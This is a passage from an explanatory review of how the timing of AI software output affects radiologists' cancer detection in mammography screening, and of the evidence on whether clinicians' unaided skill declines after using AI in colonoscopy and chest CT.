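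However, the software can't correct search errors. It had marked 41 cancer locations, and on average the radiologists neither clicked on nor reported 6.5 of them. Ordinary prompts would have pointed these out, but would also have shown all 546 false marks, more than half of which the radiologists never saw. Hiding marks until the radiologist clicks helps some readers less than others. One clicked so widely that the software displayed 444 of the 587 marked regions.

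Showing the software's output only on request does more to keep a radiologist's search independent than to keep the decision about a finding independent. A radiologist who finds a faint cancer, clicks on it and sees no mark may take that as a reason to dismiss it. The software left seven of the 40 cancers unmarked, too few to show how often radiologists dismiss a cancer this way.

Samulski and colleagues also tried a method in which readers saw no software output. For each location a reader reported, they averaged the reader's score with the software's. The radiologists' sensitivity would have been 32.7%, slightly higher than when they looked at the output themselves. Their search would have been fully independent, but the researchers doubted that clinics would readily accept such a system.

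Trafton Drew and colleagues at the University of Utah directly measured the effect on unmarked targets, although they tested students searching for letters rather than radiologists searching for cancers. According to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*, 30 students searched mammogram-like images for a perfectly formed T among Ls and imperfect Ts, with and without CAD marks. Targets appeared in either 50% or 10% of the images.

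When the software's marks were displayed, the students were much less likely to find a target it had missed. This drop was larger when only 10% of images had a target. Drew and colleagues suggest that people come to expect marks on real targets, and so require stronger evidence before reporting anything unmarked.

In a second experiment, 31 new participants saw the software's output only after they had selected a region. Missing output no longer affected their performance. The software gave them a small but significant benefit when targets were rare, and no benefit when targets were common.

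This supports the earlier concern that trials with many abnormalities underestimate the harm of concurrent display. Cancer is far rarer in screening than the targets were in either condition. But the students were searching for letters, without a radiologist's expertise or concern for a patient. The two experiments also had different participants, and the second used a text box instead of marks, so the later timing may not explain the whole difference.

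### An alert when the radiologist finds nothing

An alert after the reading can catch search errors, which output shown only on request leaves uncorrected. PRAIM, a study in the German screening programme, used software called Vara MG to give such alerts at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes two functions of the software. It tags examinations it classifies as clearly normal, and radiologists can see this tag in the worklist. It also selects about 1.5% of examinations as highly suspicious but initially keeps this hidden.

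The radiologist reads the examination without marks and enters a result. If the result is normal but the software classifies the examination as highly suspicious, the software shows an alert and marks the suspicious region. The radiologist must accept or reject the alert. If the radiologist accepts it, the case goes to a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman.

| | Examinations | Share of the row above |
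|---|---|---|
| At least one radiologist used the software | 260,739 | |
| Software rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Radiologist entered a normal result, so the alert appeared | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 | 38% |

About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. With older CAD, only about one mark in 400 was on a cancer, and the radiologist had already found many of those cancers. Radiologists had much better reason to take the deep-learning alerts seriously, yet they still rejected more than half. Nobody knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, and Eisemann and colleagues plan to examine this after two to three years of follow-up.

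They also write that screening would have missed the 204 cancers without the alerts. This may overstate the alerts' effect, because a second radiologist read every examination and might have found some of these cancers. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, and those not using it found 5.7. The 204 cancers come to 0.8 per 1,000, so the alerts could account for most of the difference.

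The normal tag can affect the radiologist's first search, but the alert can't because it appears afterwards. The software tagged 59% of the examinations in the AI group as normal. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these, compared with 30 seconds on examinations with neither a tag nor an alert. Normal examinations may take less time to read even without the tag, and the study had no reading times from the control group.

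The published counts give a rough check on whether the normal tag led radiologists to miss cancers. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations tagged as normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. Radiologists in the control group, who submitted their reports without the AI viewer, found 25 in 107,164 such examinations, or 0.23 per 1,000. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36, or 16 more than it did.

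A difference of this size could be due to chance, and radiologists chose when to use the software, so the groups may not be comparable. If the loss is real, it is small compared with the 204 cancers found after alerts. But neither figure includes cancers that both groups missed, some of which will appear only as interval cancers.

Some radiologists also did something the researchers had not expected: they read the examinations tagged as normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. The AI viewer lacked some features they wanted for suspicious cases, such as enlarging all four views together, and its annotations did not display well for colleagues who used another viewer. As with older CAD, convenience partly determined when radiologists used the output. After switching, they could not receive alerts on the examinations most likely to need them. In the control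 group, the software rated 3,140 examinations as highly suspicious, but no radiologist received an alert.

### A locked first reading in South Korea

The Korean study AI-STREAM prevented radiologists from changing the order in which they read the images and saw the software's output. Chang, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)*, followed 24,543 women at six hospitals, each with a breast radiologist who had more than ten years' experience. South Korea uses single reading, so no second person would search the images.

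In this study, the radiologist first read the mammogram without AI and recorded an assessment, which the system locked. Output from Lunit INSIGHT MMG, a product for 2D mammograms, then appeared automatically. The radiologist recorded a second assessment and made the final decision after considering both. Unlike in MASAI and PRAIM, radiologists had no score or tag during their first search.

| | Cancers found | Women recalled |
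|---|---|---|
| Breast radiologists before seeing the output | 123 | 1,100 (4.48%) |
| Breast radiologists after seeing the output | 140 | 1,113 (4.53%) |
| Software alone | 128 | 1,535 (6.25%) |

The radiologists found 17 more cancers with only 13 more recalls. Unless they had already recalled some of those 17 women for another reason, they must have withdrawn at least four recalls after seeing the output. A locked first assessment records the radiologist's initial judgment, but the radiologist does not have to follow it.

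The software missed 12 of the 140 cancers, and the radiologists found all 12, so they evidently did not abandon every finding the software left unmarked. However, the count could not include cancers missed because a radiologist withdrew a recall, since women had further tests only if the final decision was to recall them. Chang and colleagues plan to look for interval cancers in the national cancer registry, with final results due after 2026.

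Five general radiologists also read the same mammograms in a simulation. They found 95 cancers before seeing the software's output and 120 afterwards, while their recalls rose from 1,548 to 1,690. They gained more than the breast-imaging specialists but still found fewer cancers than the software did alone, so they missed at least eight that it had identified. Completing a first reading does not ensure that radiologists then use the output well.

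### Sending disagreements to another reader

In PRAIM and AI-STREAM, when the software flagged an examination that a radiologist had just read as normal, the same radiologist reviewed the flag. In an American scheme, someone else reviews it. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheme's use for tomosynthesis at 109 sites.

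The first radiologist reads each examination with DeepHealth's software, which draws boxes around suspicious lesions and rates the examination on a four-level scale. If an examination scores above a set threshold but the radiologist does not recall the woman, a breast imaging specialist reviews it. If the specialist also finds it suspicious, the two discuss it and the first radiologist makes the final decision.

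Specialists reviewed 16,763 of 208,891 examinations, or 8.0%. Radiologists found 5.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations under this scheme, up from 4.6 in an earlier period without it, and the recall rate rose from 10.6% to 11.1%. Louis and colleagues could not separate the effect of the review from the effect of using the software at the first reading. If the review produced the entire gain of about 207 cancers, roughly one review in 80 found an extra cancer, compared with one alert in 11 in PRAIM. All nine authors had financial ties to DeepHealth, and other changes between the two periods may also have affected the results.

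The specialist searches a second time only where the software has given a high score. If the software misses a woman's cancer, finding it depends on the first radiologist, who has already seen the software's reassuring output. The scheme therefore guards against dismissing correct marks but does little for cancers the software leaves unmarked.

European programmes can apply the same idea after two radiologists have read the images without AI. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection of breast cancer* (2023), software served as an additional reader, and a person reviewed the cases it flagged. Louis and colleagues reported that this detected 0.7 more cancers per 1,000 women. Of the extra cancers, 83% were invasive and 47% measured 10 mm or less.

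A British unit had a different experience, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Study: AI still not ready for routine use in mammography*. Staff reviewed 1,135 examinations that only the AI had flagged. They recalled one woman, and she did not have cancer. The software also missed eight of the 91 cancers that readers had found. The value of a later review depends on the software and its threshold, as well as on when readers see the output.

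The effect of showing the output also depends on whether the reviewers trust the software. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025) studied a Swedish trial in which two radiologists and the software each read independently before a consensus discussion. Among women recalled after the discussion, 22% of those flagged only by the software had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged only by one radiologist, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*. The software's flags may have been more accurate, but the radiologists may also have required stronger evidence before acting on them.

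If radiologists overruled the AI, they probably dismissed some cancers. Google's *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* describes a simulated review of British cases in which specialists sometimes overruled the AI when it had flagged cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected.

### Checking the finished report

Software can also show its output only after the radiologist has written the report. Ohlmann-Knafo, Ramanauskas and colleagues (2022), in *AI-based software for lung nodule detection in chest X-rays*, tested a product that compares the report with its own analysis of the image and flags only findings the radiologist may have missed. If the two agree, the software shows nothing. Because it uses the report, it can avoid flagging some findings the radiologist already knows about, such as the after-effects of a biopsy.

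Eight readers, half of them residents, looked for nodules on 247 chest X-rays. The researchers then ran the software on the images and the readers' answers. In one version, the reader received every flag from the software. In the other, a second radiologist working remotely first removed the flags that looked false.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Readers alone | 66% | 76% |
| All flags returned to the reader | 80% | 66% |
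| Flags filtered by a second radiologist | 78% | 73% |

The filter removed most of the false alarms with little loss of sensitivity. These figures rest on the assumption that readers would have accepted the flags they received. No one asked them to reconsider, whereas the radiologists in PRAIM rejected about half of their alerts. Several of the researchers worked for Oxipit, the software's maker.

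This arrangement does about as much as any software check can to keep radiologists from overlooking abnormalities the software doesn't mark, because they finish the search and the report before any output appears. A radiologist who relies on the later check may still search less carefully. A late flag is also more disruptive than an immediate one, since the radiologist may have to reopen a patient's images.

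### Time and interruptions

The arrangements differ greatly in how often they ask someone to look again. The figures below are for every 1,000 examinations.

| | What the radiologist knows before searching | Further looks per 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Risk score | Marks available on about 300 |
| PRAIM | Whether the examination has a normal tag | About 9 alerts |
| AI-STREAM | Nothing from the software | Output after all 1,000, with about 63 positive |
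| Louis and colleagues | The software's rating and marks | 80 reviews by a specialist |

PRAIM's alerts took the least time overall. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations the software rated highly suspicious. Even if the alert accounted for all of that time, it would add an average of only about one second per examination, compared with 20 seconds for reviewing the marks from older CAD. If each specialist review in the American scheme took a minute, it would add an average of about five seconds, but a second, more specialised radiologist would spend that time.

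Delaying the output does not have to make screening much slower. Second-reader use of older CAD was slow largely because the software marked most examinations, so radiologists nearly always had marks to review. Software that shows its output only when it differs strongly from the radiologist's assessment avoids most of that work. But to keep alerts rare, the manufacturer has to set a high threshold, and the software then gives no warning about many of the fainter cancers.

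These figures exclude the time radiologists need for the first search, where concurrent display saves the most time in tomosynthesis. If a programme used PRAIM's alerts with tomosynthesis, radiologists would still have to scroll through every stack without marks.

### What labels and guidance ask for

Current American labels differ on whether radiologists should read the images before seeing the software's output, and even Lunit's labels for flat mammograms and for tomosynthesis differ. A label for concurrent use allows radiologists to see the output early but does not require it. MASAI's organisers could therefore hide Transpara's marks until the end, and a hospital could do the same if its viewing software allowed it.

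Professional bodies have begun to support AI in screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper from July 2026, cites MASAI's results as confirming that AI-supported reading has a role in the future of screening. In MASAI, radiologists knew the risk score but read the images before they saw any of the software's marks. A programme that shows the marks from the start would rely on the trial's results without following its procedure.

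Programmes may also have legal reasons to care about when radiologists see the output. Eisemann and colleagues call for guidelines on when AI-supported reading can replace double reading, and for an assessment of the legal implications. A locked first assessment like AI-STREAM's would help a radiologist show that they had reached their own judgement before seeing the output. But it would also show when they had dismissed a correct alert, which a patient's lawyer could use against them.

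## Whether unaided reading skill lasts under concurrent use

A radiologist may read worse while prompts are on the screen, and after years of reading with prompts may also read worse without them. Only the second effect is deskilling, though people often confuse the two. *AI as Teammate* (2026) defines deskilling as the wasting away, through disuse, of a skill that someone once had.

Most of the evidence on misleading prompts in mammography concerns their immediate effect. The readers in the 2004 British experiment did worse when the software marked nothing, but nobody tested whether using it had made them worse at reading alone. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes a newer reader study with 60 mammograms, 14 of them with cancers that the AI had missed. On those 14, radiologists' sensitivity was 32% higher without the AI than with it. A radiologist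 misled in this way might still read just as well without the software.

Poor performance with the software off does not prove a loss of skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment outside medicine in which one group solved 12 problems with AI help and another solved them without it. Both groups then worked unaided, and the group that had lost its help solved fewer problems and skipped more. Help with only 12 problems is very unlikely to have destroyed an ability they already had, and the skipping suggests that they gave up sooner. To distinguish reduced effort from lost skill, researchers would have to measure how quickly performance recovers.

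If concurrent use caused a lasting loss of unaided reading skill, radiologists would find fewer of the cancers the software fails to mark, even in a clinic where the software never broke down. This would be in addition to any immediate effect of the missing mark.

### How prompts might erode skill, and how they might teach

If radiologists follow the second-reader rule, every examination gives them practice in searching a whole mammogram. They also get feedback within seconds when the software correctly marks something they overlooked. Older CAD gave poor feedback because nearly all its marks were false. The German alerts were rarer and far more often right, so they give better feedback.

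In concurrent use, a radiologist who goes straight to the marks gets more practice at judging findings and less at searching for them. They also get weaker feedback, because when a cancer is marked from the start, they never learn whether they would have noticed it alone. Each shortcut may be reasonable, but *AI as Teammate* argues that together they gradually weaken the skill of reading unaided.

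This argument depends on how radiologists search, which the software's label only partly determines. A radiologist who still searches the whole mammogram during concurrent use gets nearly the same practice as before. Most of the radiologists Zheng and colleagues watched had stopped searching fully for microcalcifications, even though their software was labelled for second-reader use.

Concurrent use could instead improve unaided reading, since a radiologist who repeatedly sees the software outline faint distortions may start to notice them unprompted. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on colonoscopy, makes this case, mainly for doctors who already detect well. The form of the help probably matters. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which school students with unrestricted AI help did worse afterwards on unaided mathematics, while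 a tutor that guided them in steps largely avoided the harm. But detection software can teach radiologists only about the kinds of cancer it marks, so they have to keep up their skill at finding the other kinds on their own.

### The same radiologists at two sites

Melissa Wein and Colin Hansen of the Medical College of Wisconsin could compare readings with and without CAD because their group worked at a hospital without it and in 2013 also began to cover a community practice that used it. Ridley, in *How will AI impact image interpretation process?*, reports their results for four radiologists who read at both places over three years.

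The radiologists recalled 545 of 4,874 women at the site with CAD and 876 of 7,946 at the hospital. Ridley gives the rates as 11.8% and 11%, although the counts give 11.2% and 11.0%. Either way, the difference was not statistically significant. Wein had wondered whether the marks would increase recalls through the power of suggestion, but on average they did not.

This comparison can't show whether the radiologists were losing skill. It measured recalls but not cancers, and a radiologist can recall the same number of women while missing more cancers. It also compared two sites over the same years, when all four radiologists were already using CAD at one of them. Comparing their hospital readings before and after 2013 would have been a better test, but it would have had little statistical power. At average American rates, 7,946 examinations include fewer than 50 cancers, of which radiologists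 miss about six.

Wein asked whether radiologists might become too dependent on CAD and miss cancers it had not marked. By then the hospital had adopted CAD too, so the group no longer read mammograms without it at any site.

Two larger studies also did not compare radiologists' unaided reading before and after a period of CAD use. A film-era study by Gromet, described in AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, compared 112,413 unaided first readings by nine radiologists with 118,808 single readings by the same nine using CAD. Both this study and the American registry comparison of 107 radiologists tested the software's benefit.

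### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of a decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes precancerous polyps called adenomas. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using software in late 2021 to mark polyps on the live picture. As part of a trial, the centres switched the software on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still worked without it on some days. Budzyń and colleagues compared those unaided procedures with ones from the three months before the software was introduced.

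| | Before the software | After, with the software off |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 |
| Share in which the doctor found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Colonoscopies that found cancer | 6 | 8 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years' experience on average.

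The detection rate depends partly on how many patients have adenomas, so a fall doesn't necessarily mean that doctors missed more of them. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The later patients were slightly younger, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower in the later patients than in the earlier ones. The adjustment can't account for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

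The centres were also much busier in the later period, with 1,382 of these colonoscopies, including those done with the software on, compared with 795 earlier. Doctors may have inspected the bowel more quickly, but the study had no data on how long they took.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The first result is weak evidence, because adenomas per colonoscopy fell by a fifth, about as much in proportion as the detection rate, but varied too much between patients for the fall to reach significance. The steady rate of advanced adenomas is stronger evidence, although a doctor whose search was getting worse would probably miss small, faint adenomas first.

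The detection rate also fell more among the five female doctors, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 male doctors, from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women account for about two-thirds of the shortfall in detections, though they did only about a quarter of the later procedures. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large drops at centres with high starting rates may be regression to the mean, in which a few unusually good months are followed by ordinary ones.

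Even if the fall is real, it came very quickly for a loss of skill. The later period included 734 colonoscopies with the software on, or about 39 per doctor, which seems too few to undo decades of practice. A change of effort or habit is more plausible, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when working without AI.

The journal published several letters in reply. Levartovsky and Kopylov cited an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the bowel wall when the software was on, and argued that doctors were waiting for its cues instead of searching. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, preferred the term "skill reallocation". If software reliably spots polyps, doctors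 may practise spotting them less and focus more on exposing the whole bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong.

In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials. Co-author Yuichi Mori told Lenharo for *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) that deskilling had no established solution.

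### Three years in a Japanese hospital

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in doctors' unaided detection. A Japanese hospital installed detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms, and the researchers tracked detection in both kinds of room from 2021 to 2023. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived continued to improve in the rooms without it. The other doctors' detection rates stayed about the same.

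Three years is a much better test of lasting skill than three months. But doctors gain experience over three years anyway, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so the improvement may have had nothing to do with the prompts. The study also took place at a single hospital, and its team included developers of the software.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* contrasts this result with a decline in Poland that it says occurred especially among less experienced doctors. Inexperience can't explain the difference, because all the Polish doctors were experienced. Differences in the patients and the length of follow-up are more likely reasons.

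A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors in the rooms without the software found larger adenomas more often, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that prompts for trivial growths distract doctors from serious ones. This would be an immediate effect of having the software on, and doctors could still keep their skill when it is off. The large difference in cancers could also mean that the two groups of patients were less alike than they seemed.

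### Rereading chest scans without AI

The closest test in radiology used chest CT scans. In *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), three senior radiologists stopped using AI after about 26 months of routine use. Each then reread the scans they had reported before they had any AI for chest CT, 980 in total, and read them again after three months without AI.

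| Reading of the same 980 scans | Scans with a reported nodule |
|---|---|
| Original clinical reports, before AI | 370 (37.8%) |
| Reread unaided after about 26 months of AI use | 260 (26.5%) |
| Reread again after three months without AI | 423 (43.2%) |

The scans were the same each time, so a change of patients can't explain these results. The drop was mainly in nodules of 5 mm or less, which radiologists may have got used to leaving to the software, much as American radiologists left microcalcifications to CAD. If so, the recovery suggests that they had got out of the habit of searching for these nodules and could return to it.

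However, the readings were done under different conditions. The first readings were clinical reports on patients, and the later ones were research readings from the images alone. The radiologists had also seen the scans only a few months before the third reading. Wu and colleagues had no independent record of which nodules were real, so some of the extra nodules reported in the third reading may have been false alarms. The study included only three radiologists, so its results need to be tested in a better one.

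There seems to be no published test of this kind for mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on skill after AI use in only one study, the Polish one. Some studies whose titles suggest they test lasting skill measure something else. For example, *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) compared radiology residents' readings with and without AI, which again tests the immediate effect.

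### Why routine data would not show a decline

*AI as Teammate* describes deskilling as the most visible harm of relying on AI, because people do worse on assessments they used to pass. But the decline is visible only if someone still assesses them without the software. Under concurrent use, the radiologist makes the final decision with the software's output in view, and there is no record of what they would have decided alone.

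*Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography* (2025) followed junior radiologists at a Beijing hospital for three years after the hospital introduced AI. The share of nodules they missed fell from 7.06% in the first year to 4.07% in the third. But they wrote all these reports with AI available, and the reports were judged against the opinions of senior radiologists who also had it. The figures therefore don't show whether the juniors' unaided reading improved or deteriorated.

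The same would happen in mammography. Suppose software marks 90% of cancers, and radiologists' unaided sensitivity falls by 10 percentage points. If the prompts fully make up for the loss on marked cancers, the loss affects only the unmarked 10%, and recorded sensitivity falls by one point. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year sees about 30 cancers, three of them unmarked, and would miss one more cancer roughly every three years. Such a radiologist already misses about four cancers in an ordinary year, so nobody could detect the increase.

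Second-reader use solves this problem only if the system stores the first decision, as it did in the Korean study. A programme that locks the first reading could track its radiologists' unaided detection each year. But the radiologists would still know that the software was about to check them. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which detection fell when readers expected such support, so a low detection rate might be partly due to reduced effort.

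### A study that could detect one

A convincing study would randomly assign radiologists to concurrent use, to second-reader use with a locked first reading, or to reading without software, for at least a year or two. All would take the same unaided tests at the start and at intervals afterwards, knowing that no software output would follow. The tests would use past mammograms with known outcomes, including cancers the software misses. The group without software is needed because detection can change over time for other reasons. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* makes the same point about the Polish study, whose before-and-after design could not isolate the effect of AI. A final test after three months of unaided work would help show whether radiologists had lost the skill or only fallen out of the habit of using it.

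Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work for one period with the software and another without it. This design needs fewer people, but it works poorly when an effect lasts. Doctors who started with the software would carry any loss of skill into their unaided period, making the difference between the two periods look too small.

The trial would also have to be large. If each test contained 60 cancers and a radiologist typically found 80% of them, chance alone would often move that radiologist's score by seven percentage points from one test to the next. Allowing for some real differences between radiologists, a trial would need about 50 radiologists in each group to detect an average loss of five points, whereas the ProFound AI study had 24 in total. Gromet also thought it ethically difficult to randomise women to a single reading without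 CAD, although a programme with two human readers could avoid that problem.

A screening programme could collect weaker evidence without a trial. On a random 5% of examinations, the system could withhold the software's output until the radiologist had recorded a decision, then show it, so that no woman would lose the benefit of the software. A programme with 400,000 examinations a year would obtain unaided decisions on about 120 cancers a year. With that number, it could detect a fall of about 12 percentage points in the share of cancers detected unaided from one year to the next, but detecting a smaller fall would take several years. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend something similar for colonoscopy, with regular periods of practice without AI and separate audits of performance with and without it. Regular unaided practice might also slow the decline that the audits are meant to detect.
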